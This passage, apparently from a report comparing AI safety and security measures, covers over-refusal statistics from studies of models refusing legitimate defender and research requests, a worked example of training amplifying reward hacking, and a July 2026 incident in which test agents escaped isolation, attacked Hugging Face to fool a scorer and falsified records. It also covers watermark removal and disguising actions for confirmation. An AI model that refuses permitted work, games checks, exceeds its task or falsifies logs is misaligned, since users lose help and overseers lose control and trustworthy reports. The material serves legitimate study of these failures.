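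The number of steps an attacker needs is also less reliable than it looks, because two models with identical behaviour can recover at different speeds. Suppose a model's answer depends on the product of two numbers, q and k, which both equal 1. Multiplying q by ten and dividing k by ten leaves the product and every answer unchanged. But one small step of ordinary training moves the product by an amount proportional to q² + k², which is 2 before the rescaling and about 100 after it. The rescaled model would start to relearn about 50 times as fast. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this kind of rescaling to a model from *Deep Ignorance*. The paper also constructs a mathematical case in which a model recovers in one step after complete filtering. A developer who reports that a model withstood 10,000 steps therefore has to say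 which training method and settings the attacker used.

A damaged model can also appear to resist attempts to recover dangerous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way of confining such knowledge to one part of a model so that developers can remove it. At first, the method seemed to resist recovery for as long as strict data filtering. But the model had also lost some general knowledge, and when compared with filtered models that had lost the same amount, it resisted recovery only about as long as a model with a weaker filter.

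The simplest way to get around data filtering is to give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. An assistant that can search the web may therefore find much of what its developer filtered out, either by accident or because someone asks it to. This ability can be an advantage in a hosted model, because the developer can give trusted users a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

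### Watermarks

Before each word, a typical text watermark uses a secret key to mark a different half of the vocabulary as "green" and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Someone with the key can then count the green words in a text. In 200 words by a human writer, about 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

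Ordinary editing weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily destroy it. Suppose an editor who isn't thinking about the watermark replaces one word in five. If each green list depends on the previous word, every replacement can also change whether the next word counts as green, so about 64% of the words keep their original status. The expected count falls from 140 to about 126, which is 3.6 standard deviations above chance. This is still strong evidence about a single text, but it is weaker for a school that checks 100,000 essays. If the school used a threshold that wrongly flags one human text in 5,000, it would accuse about 20 honest students.

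If someone has another model reword the whole text, the count returns to about 100. Short texts give weak evidence even without an attacker. In a 25-word message, a watermark of the same strength produces a count only two standard deviations above chance.

Image watermarks work similarly, by spreading a faint pattern across the pixels. Designers can make the pattern survive compression, cropping and resizing, which happen whenever people share pictures. But an attacker can have another image model redraw the picture, which can remove the pattern while keeping what people see. An attacker may also copy a watermark onto a real photograph to make it look fake. A watermark therefore suggests that an AI system made the material, but a missing watermark proves very little, because the material may have come from an open model whose user switched the watermark off.

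### Permissions and confirmation

Unlike every measure so far, removing a permission, such as the ability to delete files, doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Neither do the rules that a separate program enforces in Doshi and colleagues' design for a calendar agent.

It is hard to know which permissions can cause which harms. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to leak information in other ways. Amazon's Q, for example, could leak a chat history through a link. Removing the obvious permission is usually enough to prevent accidental leaks, since a confused assistant is unlikely to hide private information in a web address. To protect against attackers, the developer has to find every route by which information can leave.

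Many permissions are too useful to remove, but the developer can require the user to confirm irreversible actions, such as sending a file outside the company. This works well when the AI confuses two people called Chris, as long as the screen shows the recipient's full name and address. The user knows which Chris should get the contract, and nobody has disguised the mistake.

An attacker can try to disguise a harmful action so that the user approves it. A hidden instruction could make the assistant send a contract to an address one letter different from a real supplier's, or describe the action as "send meeting notes". A separate program should therefore write the confirmation from the actual command, with the real file name and recipient, and warn about addresses the user has never written to. Someone who approves 50 routine actions a day will probably stop reading the confirmations, and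 an attacker needs only one careless approval. Saving confirmations for the few actions that can't be undone makes them more useful against both accidents and attackers.

### What to expect from each measure

Every safety measure has gaps, so developers combine several measures, but this helps less if the gaps overlap. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded, through reasoning rather than measurement, that the techniques share many weaknesses.

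O'Brien and colleagues tested two measures with different weaknesses. A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge but can still use it if someone supplies it in a document. Circuit breaking makes the model worse at using such a document. Together, the two measures resisted several attacks better than either did alone, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document got past them. The combination therefore protects better against accidents and simple attacks than against determined attackers.

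The table compares the measures. Where it gives no figure, the entry follows from how the measure works.

| Measure | Result without an attacker | Result with an attacker | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | 41% fewer changes of label under mild disturbances | 0.6% of images labelled correctly, on a different classifier | Steadier labels, but no security |
| Refusal training | 80% acceptable answers to plain harmful requests, averaged over 39 models | 60% with known jailbreaks, and probably less with adaptive ones | Stops most people who simply ask |
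| Content filters | From 4% to 100% of openly harmful examples caught, depending on the filter | None of ten disguised examples caught | Catches careless misuse if the filter is good |
| Defences against fine-tuning (CRL) | Harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 undefended | 0.85 with or without the defence | Reduces accidental damage, so test again after every change |
| Instructions not to copy | Copied text down from about 16% to 6% for Llama 3.1, with rare long copies remaining | No protection against someone who extracts text deliberately | Less routine copying, but memorised text stays in the model |
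| Unlearning | Works under normal questions, but harmless fine-tuning can undo it | Undone within several hundred steps of fine-tuning | Useful mainly when nobody else can retrain the model |
| Data filtering | Dangerous knowledge stays low, even after harmless fine-tuning | Resists up to 10,000 steps, but not a supplied document | The most durable protection for open models, though not permanent |
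| Watermarks | Survive light editing of long texts | Complete rewording removes them | Label honest use and can't prove that a person wrote something |
| Removing permissions | Prevents any accident that needs the permission | Prevents any attack that needs it | Strong in both cases if no other route leads to the same harm |
| Confirming irreversible actions | Catches mistakes that the user can recognise | Fails if the attacker makes the action look routine | Good against accidents, and a useful obstacle to attacks |

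## Can protection against one kind of failure worsen the other?

A measure that keeps attackers out can also keep out people who urgently need to get in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities around the world required reinforced cockpit doors. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot kept the door locked and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. French air accident investigators (BEA) found that the co-pilot didn't respond to requests to enter made by keypad and intercom. In the last two minutes, the cockpit recorder picked up noises like violent blows on the door, but the door held. The crash killed all 150 people on board.

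The door's design did allow for pilots who collapsed. Crew in the cabin could type an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody there responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. To stop a hijacker who had obtained the code, a pilot could move a switch to "LOCK", which overrode the code and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and this same switch kept the captain out.

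The co-pilot acted deliberately, so this was not an accident. But the people who wrote the rules for the doors had assumed attackers would be outside the cockpit. BEA considered several new designs, including fingerprint locks and a key that a pilot could take when leaving the cockpit. It concluded that each would either weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit. It still considered hijackers a greater threat than suicidal pilots, so it didn't recommend changing the doors.

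### Why stricter measures also stop legitimate users

The captain and a hijacker with a stolen code would have pressed the same keys on the keypad, so no setting of the lock could have admitted one and kept out the other. AI developers have the same difficulty when an attacker and a legitimate user send similar requests. Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. This failure involves no attacker, and it can do harm if the user needs help urgently.

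Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests about computer security, 100 of them from attackers. A stricter filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests, up from 80%, but also blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, up from 1%. It stops 15 more malicious requests and about 40,000 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if a single attack could be catastrophic. But the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because attackers who fail can reword their requests and try again, while busy legitimate users may give up.

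Making the existing filter stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The developer can improve both results only by finding a better way to distinguish the two groups, such as account verification.

### What adversarial training did to image classifiers

Researchers studied this kind of trade-off in image classifiers years before chatbots became popular. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses worst-case disturbances. These are their results for small colour photographs:

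| Largest change to each colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | Ordinary training, normal images | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, normal images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Preparing for the strongest attack lowered accuracy on normal images by about 13 percentage points. Using normal images for half of the training recovered about five of those points but lowered accuracy under attack by about four.

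Tsipras and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which no classifier can avoid the trade-off. One feature of each input indicates the right label 95% of the time, and a small disturbance can't reverse it. Many other features are only weakly informative. If there are 10,000 of them, each might be right 51% of the time, yet a classifier that averages them would be right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature slightly can make the average wrong 99.9% of the time. Relying on the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. They proved that, on data like this, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

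Real photographs may not have this structure, and the trade-off didn't always appear in practice. When training images were scarce, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on normal images, especially for handwritten digits.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier rely more on an object's background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained classifiers on images with altered backgrounds. Replacing a background typical of the object's class with a random one cut accuracy by 9.7% for an ordinary classifier and by 18.9% for one trained against strong attacks. This was one of the larger effects, but 14 of the 20 classifiers lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts.

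Moayeri and colleagues explain this reliance on the background as a sensible response to an attacker who can make only limited changes to an image. If a classifier uses only the cow, the attacker can concentrate every permitted change there. If it also uses the grass, the attacker has to spread the changes more thinly. But the classifier then does worse when a cow is on a beach, which can happen without any attacker.

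Noise and blur affect the cow and the grass alike, and adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on noisy or blurred images beyond the general loss. In their earlier work on small colour images, Ford and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers tolerated more random noise before their error rate reached 1%. This is compatible with the results of Tsipras and colleagues, because a classifier can get worse on clean images and better on noisy ones. A developer can't measure the side effects of a defence with a single test for accidents, because a defended classifier might pass a noise test and still do badly on clean photographs or unfamiliar backgrounds.

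### Risky answers and needless refusals

A test that contains only harmful requests can't reveal over-refusal in a language model, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) therefore pairs each of its 500 adversarial requests about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless request on a similar subject. In one pair, the adversarial request asks for laboratory instructions for making a nerve agent, and the harmless one asks for instructions for making aspirin.

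Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial request, such as whether the answer gave specific quantities of ingredients. Three language models answered these questions about each response and decided by majority vote. The average risk score is the average percentage of questions with the answer "yes". The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. These are the scores of five of the 26 models:

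| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

Models that gave fewer risky answers usually refused more harmless requests, but the number of extra refusals for a given reduction in risk varied a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about eight points lower than o1 on risk but refused four times as many harmless requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were worse than the median model on both measures, so frequent refusals don't guarantee safety.

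An attacker who could choose the weakest of the 26 models for each request would get a risk score of 89, while ordinary users of a strict model would still have some harmless requests refused. The models are now old, and Knight and colleagues used only fixed, single-message attacks. The harmless requests may also be too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A question about aspirin is very different from one about a nerve agent, but a chemist working on an antidote might ask questions much closer to an attacker's.

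### When the legitimate user is a defender

People who defend computer networks often have to write like attackers, because they study malicious software, look for weaknesses in their own systems and ask how exploits work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 real requests that defenders made to language models in an American college competition, where students defend live systems against professional attackers.

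The models refused 12.2% of them outright, according to Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study for the AI company Scale. The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
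| Log analysis | 0% |

Vocabulary seems to explain much of this. The model refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Telling the model that the work was authorised also increased refusals. When the researchers removed such statements from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

A model has good reason not to trust a user's claim to be authorised, since an attacker can type the same words. But the claim is not a good reason to be more suspicious of that user than of someone who doesn't make it. Campbell recommends that developers confirm authorisation through the system itself rather than rely on what a user writes. A company could, for example, give its security team verified accounts. That would help defenders without making the model more trusting of strangers, though an attacker who stole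 such an account would benefit too.

The study included no attackers, so it can't show whether the refusals did more good than harm. A model that refused 44% of hardening requests might also have stopped many attacks, or almost none. Campbell and colleagues also warn that an autonomous agent defending a network can't reword a refused request or try again, as a student can. A single refusal may therefore leave a weakness in the network unfixed.

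### Over-refusal in newer models

Newer models rarely refuse the most obviously harmless requests, such as explaining how to "kill" a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests on XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set. A developer who still relied on XSTest would conclude that over-refusal had almost disappeared.

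Models that handle harmful requests more safely still tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless requests. The correlation describes how developers have built their models so far, and it doesn't prove that a model can't do well on both.

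Models don't always refuse riskier requests more often. *RefusalBench* (2026) sorts questions about biological research into benign, borderline and dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harmful purposes. Models refused 20.0% of the benign requests on average, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of the benign requests (57.9%) than of the borderline ones (51.9%), so its caution greatly hindered legitimate researchers without singling out the riskier questions.

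Refusals can also disable a security measure. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences for biological danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. If Sonnet 5 had flagged every toxin stand-in it agreed to screen, its detection rate would have been 100% with refusals excluded, but it would have caught only 43 of the 100. An operator could treat each refusal as an alarm, but Sonnet 5 would then have raised false alarms for at least 37 harmless sequences.

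### When a safety response lets an attacker in

Protection against accidents can help attackers too. On the Germanwings aircraft, the cockpit door unlocked if its locking system lost power. This would let the crew through after an electrical fault, but it would also help a hijacker who found a way to cut the power.

Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, looked for openings of this kind in a simulated chemical plant. They combined an attack graph of how an intruder could move between computers, a fault tree of how one fault could lead to another, and event trees of the safety responses to each fault. The combined model covered 32 faults and about 190 safety responses. They then used a planning program to search for a sequence of events that would let someone already inside the plant's office network rupture the reactor.

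With only the attacks and faults in the model, the program found no such sequence. The intruder could interfere with a pressure sensor but could get no further. When the researchers added the safety responses, the program found a route in 0.8 seconds:

1. The intruder causes the sensor fault, and an alarm alerts the operator.
2. The operator follows the safety procedure, which requires checking the plant's control program from an engineering workstation.
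3. The workstation is normally disconnected, so the check brings it onto the network, where the intruder can reach it.
4. The intruder uses it to change the pressure settings, and further faults lead to the rupture.

The operator does everything correctly. Skipping the check would close this route, but a genuine fault in the control program might then go unnoticed. Podder and colleagues instead recommend isolating the workstation while the operator uses it, which stopped the attack in the model.

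They also replayed the attack step by step on a test network connected to the simulated plant, which is better evidence than the model alone. The test shows that the route exists in this one design, but not how common such routes are. The analysis covers only known software weaknesses and assumes that the safety responses follow a fixed script. It is still useful in practice, because an attacker may cause a minor fault just to trigger the safety response.

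### Reporting gains and losses together

Suppose the developer of the office assistant introduces a stricter filter against hidden instructions in emails. The developer tests both filters and gets these invented results:

| Test | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that succeed against the assistant, with an adaptive attacker | 10% | 4% |
| All genuine emails wrongly blocked | 1% | 2% |
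| Genuine emails about security incidents wrongly blocked | 3% | 40% |
| Emails that the filter fails to check | 0.1% | 3% |

With the new filter, the company's security team would lose two in five of its most urgent messages. The attack result alone would not show this loss. It would make the filter look like a clear improvement, and the average for genuine emails suggests that the filter does little harm. The developer therefore has to report both an average for everyone and separate results for the legitimate users who most resemble attackers.

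Unchecked emails need to be reported separately, because leaving them out would make the filter look better than it is, just as leaving out refusals would make Claude Sonnet 5 look like a better screener. The developer also has to say what happens to these emails. If the assistant reads them anyway, an attacker can try to write emails that make the filter fail. If it blocks them, more genuine messages go missing. In both cases, the attack test has to include deliberate attempts to trigger the fallback.

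The developer should also test both filters at several levels of strictness. Perhaps the old filter, on a stricter setting, would also cut successful attacks to 4% while blocking only 10% of the emails about security incidents. The new filter would then be worse than the old one, but the developer would miss this by testing each filter on only one setting.

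## What if the source of harm is neither an accident nor an outside attacker?

A developer who tests for accidents and attacks separately has to decide which result applies to each threat. The decision is easy when the threat is a misread file name (an accident) or a competitor's hidden instruction (an attack). It is harder when users cause harm without meaning to, when competition between companies causes the harm, or when an AI system gets around the measures meant to restrain it.

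### Users who are hard to classify

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to sound like an American teenager. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to and that it picked up phrases from conversations. They got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, then a Microsoft vice-president, blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness the company had overlooked. But many of the users probably just wanted to see what the chatbot would say.

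Pranksters' motives make little difference to the choice of test, because pranksters who compare notes and try again search for weaknesses as effectively as people with a grudge. Microsoft had run user studies before launching its chatbot, but people who politely try out a chatbot reveal little about what happens when a crowd competes to make it produce the worst post.

A distressed user is a harder case. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide helpline when they first mentioned suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. The user keeps returning to the subject, adds details and objects to refusals, much as an attacker would, but without intending to defeat the safeguards.

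Longer conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation of 500 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. A test that sends single messages would miss most of this risk. A jailbreak test might miss it too, because the distressed user disguises nothing. Developers need long test conversations with simulated users who persist without a plan. The right response also differs, since closing the account may stop an attacker but could leave a suicidal person with less help.

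### Harm that no single person causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that dividing risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system malfunctioned. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. They compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, as well as what set it off.

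One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped a crisis become a general war. Historians still debate this, but it illustrates how a technology can contribute to a disaster while working as intended.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a technical accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

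Testing the brake in ordinary traffic or with deliberate tricks would not have revealed this problem. Someone had to ask who could switch the brake off and what they stood to gain. Mylius asked similar questions in a hazard analysis that identified commercial pressure as a cause of delay.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects more strongly to the two-way division. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he says he thinks most existential risk (x-risk) from AI, which includes the risk of human extinction, is structural, like climate change. In his view, calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted it, when he thinks the likelier culprits are people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

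Several readers disputed what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Krueger that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another reader noted that the official inquiry into the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island used "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

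Krueger is right that choosing only between accident and misuse is a poor way to assign responsibility, since an accidental failure can still be foreseeable and negligent. The label helps a tester choose between sampling ordinary use and simulating an attacker, but it doesn't determine whom a court or regulator should blame. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* explains that structural risks overlap with both accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes.

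### When training searches for loopholes

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. It requires no attacker, and a very simple process can produce it.

Take a model that learns to write software. A checking program runs tests on each answer and rewards the model if they pass. At first, 99% of the model's attempts are honest, and one in five of those passes. The other 1% use a trick that always makes the tests pass without solving the problem. Suppose each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it earns a reward. The ratio of tricks to honest attempts then grows fivefold in every round:

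| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

A developer who tested the checking program on the original model's answers would have seen tricks fool it in only 1% of attempts. After four rounds of training, they fool it in 86%. The checking program hasn't changed, but training has steadily selected the answers it judges wrongly.

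Many plans for making a powerful model safe rely on helper models that reward it, supervise it or check its work. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) warns that if these helpers have weaknesses, the main model may learn to exploit them. The "adversary" need not be clever, because it may just be the training algorithm.

FAR.AI judged the risk by how able the main model is to exploit the helper and how much it gains by doing so. It rated the risk high when a helper's verdict directly trains the main model, as in training on human feedback, and low to medium for imitation learning, where the model copies examples, and for tools that only audit a finished model. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but FAR.AI did have experimental evidence that strong performance doesn't make a system hard to exploit. Its researchers had trained a program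 to play against KataGo, a Go program, using less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. Their program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

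Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model before the incident. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to use the board.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

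METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it, rather than trying to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer to any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. They spent days trying to defeat this check, but OpenAI's scorer didn't make it, and the answers they already had would have been enough.

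The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly because they expected the board's research into cheating to be useful, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries. The false entries it noticed were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

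The findings on scale are firmer than those on motive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long records. The investigators inferred motives largely from the investigated agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed questions left out how training had produced the behaviour. But OpenAI's own inquiry also found that many agents kept attacking because of their beliefs about the scorer.

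OpenAI's inquiry also suggests that the behaviour came from training. Cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. A model can carry habits like this into a test even though the test's score no longer trains it. This helps explain why the agents tried to fool the scorer in a test, although FAR.AI had considered tools that only evaluate a model to be less likely targets.

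OpenAI caused the break-in by accident, but Hugging Face still faced an outside attacker that found and exploited weaknesses. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, before OpenAI identified itself as the source. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said that investigators had found no evidence of malicious intent (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Hugging Face would have needed the same defences if a criminal had launched the agents.

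The incident had organisational causes too. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Better isolation or a different decision in June might have prevented the break-in.

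OpenAI also found that the usual ChatGPT software and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. This greatly improves average behaviour, but it may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once and can share what they find.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Cotra presents this as a personal opinion, and nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. On either view, an automatic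 scorer and weak isolation were not enough to contain them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Is a misaligned system a safety problem or a security problem?

A misaligned system pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem because nobody attacked the system. This makes sense for deciding who should fix the model, since better training may fix it, but it is less helpful for choosing a test. The checksum, their own example of a safety tool, would work as poorly against an agent looking for a way past it as it does against Eve.

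Google DeepMind avoids this difficulty by giving misalignment a category of its own. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

| Area | What happens | Main source of risk | Example |
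|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm against the developer's wishes | A hostile user | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A hostile AI system | A model gives answers it knows are wrong, and its human overseers accept them |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | A complicated world | An agent overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
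| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems together cause harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented | Incentives and culture | Rival armies adopt risky autonomous weapons because each fears falling behind |

The weapons example is based on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's discussion, and the others come from Shah and colleagues, who chose the areas because each calls for different remedies. They expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Against misalignment, they propose that developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful aims. In case that fails, developers would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy, and limit and monitor what it can do.

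Shah and colleagues stress that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. A misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it escape its developer's control. Their division between misalignment and mistakes also depends on what a system "knows", which is difficult to establish. They use the word very broadly, counting even an "instinctive" bias acquired in training as knowledge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face easily fit under misalignment, because many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task. The case of the software-writing model is less clear, since nothing in the example shows whether it knows that its trick is cheating.

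### Judging by behaviour instead of motive

A tester can avoid the question of knowledge by asking whether the cause of the failure searches for weaknesses and adapts to the measure. Bacteria have no motives, but they evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug that works today may fail in a few years. A training algorithm that favours whatever passes a check has no motives either. The question applies to people and AI systems alike:

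| Cause of failure | Does anyone intend harm? | Does it search and adapt? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misreads an unclear request | No | No | A sample of ordinary tasks |
| A fraudster asks once and gives up | Yes | No | Plain harmful requests |
| Pranksters provoke a chatbot | Some may | Yes | An adaptive attack |
| A distressed user keeps returning to a subject | No | Partly, without a plan | Long conversations with persistent simulated users |
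| A model earns rewards for passing checks | No | Yes | A model that tries to beat the checks |
| A company switches off a safeguard to keep up with rivals | Usually not | The company changes the safeguard itself | A review of who can switch it off, and why they might |

This settles the case of the fraudster who simply asks for help, which fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions. The fraudster intends harm, but a single plain request is no harder for the safeguard to handle than an innocent one with the same wording. If the fraudster starts rewording the request after a refusal, the developer needs the results of an adaptive test.

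The same question applies when a model can try to pass a check thousands of times with feedback. The check's average failure rate is then a poor guide to how well it will work, whether or not anyone would call the model an adversary. The answer is often a matter of degree, so a tester has to describe the model's budget and feedback as fully as they would a human attacker's.

Motive still matters after the test because different motives call for different responses. A prankster, a suicidal user and a misaligned model may all get past the same filter, but the company might block the prankster, find help for the suicidal user and retrain the model. Courts also consider what people intended and what they should have foreseen, and a behavioural test doesn't address that part of Krueger's objection.

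Structural risks also fit neither category well. Competition can push companies to drop one safeguard after another when those safeguards slow them down. This resembles an attacker's search for weaknesses, but no red team can reproduce it by attacking a single system. Reducing competitive pressure usually takes rules or agreements that bind all the competitors.

The most serious gap concerns a system that could search for weaknesses but hasn't yet done so. An agent may behave well because its tasks are easy, because it can't communicate with other agents, or because it recognises a test. A developer who judged it only by its past behaviour would put it in the first row of the table. The agents in OpenAI's test caused the most trouble when they had impossible tasks, a lot of time and a way to share discoveries. A developer should therefore create those conditions in a properly isolated test,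 and should also tell a model how the safeguards work and instruct it to get past them. Shah and colleagues recommend giving human red teams a similar advantage, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers.

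## What do developers, standards and laws require for each case?

A developer who has tested a safety measure must turn the results into claims that customers, regulators and courts can rely on. A claim about accidents should give a failure rate under stated conditions, while a claim about attacks should specify the type of attacker, the attacker's access, and how much time and money the attacker could spend without defeating the measure.

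### Two claims about one filter

Suppose the developer of the office assistant adds a content filter that reads every outgoing message and blocks confidential files addressed to the wrong outsider. The filter is meant to catch both the wrong Chris and the competitor's hidden instruction. With invented figures, the two claims might read:

> The accident test used 2,000 messages in English and French in which the assistant had mistakenly attached a confidential file or picked the wrong outside recipient. Version 2.1 of the filter missed 12 of them (0.6%), and its true miss rate for such messages is probably below 1%. It also blocked 100 of 50,000 legitimate messages (0.2%). The test did not include other languages or scanned documents.

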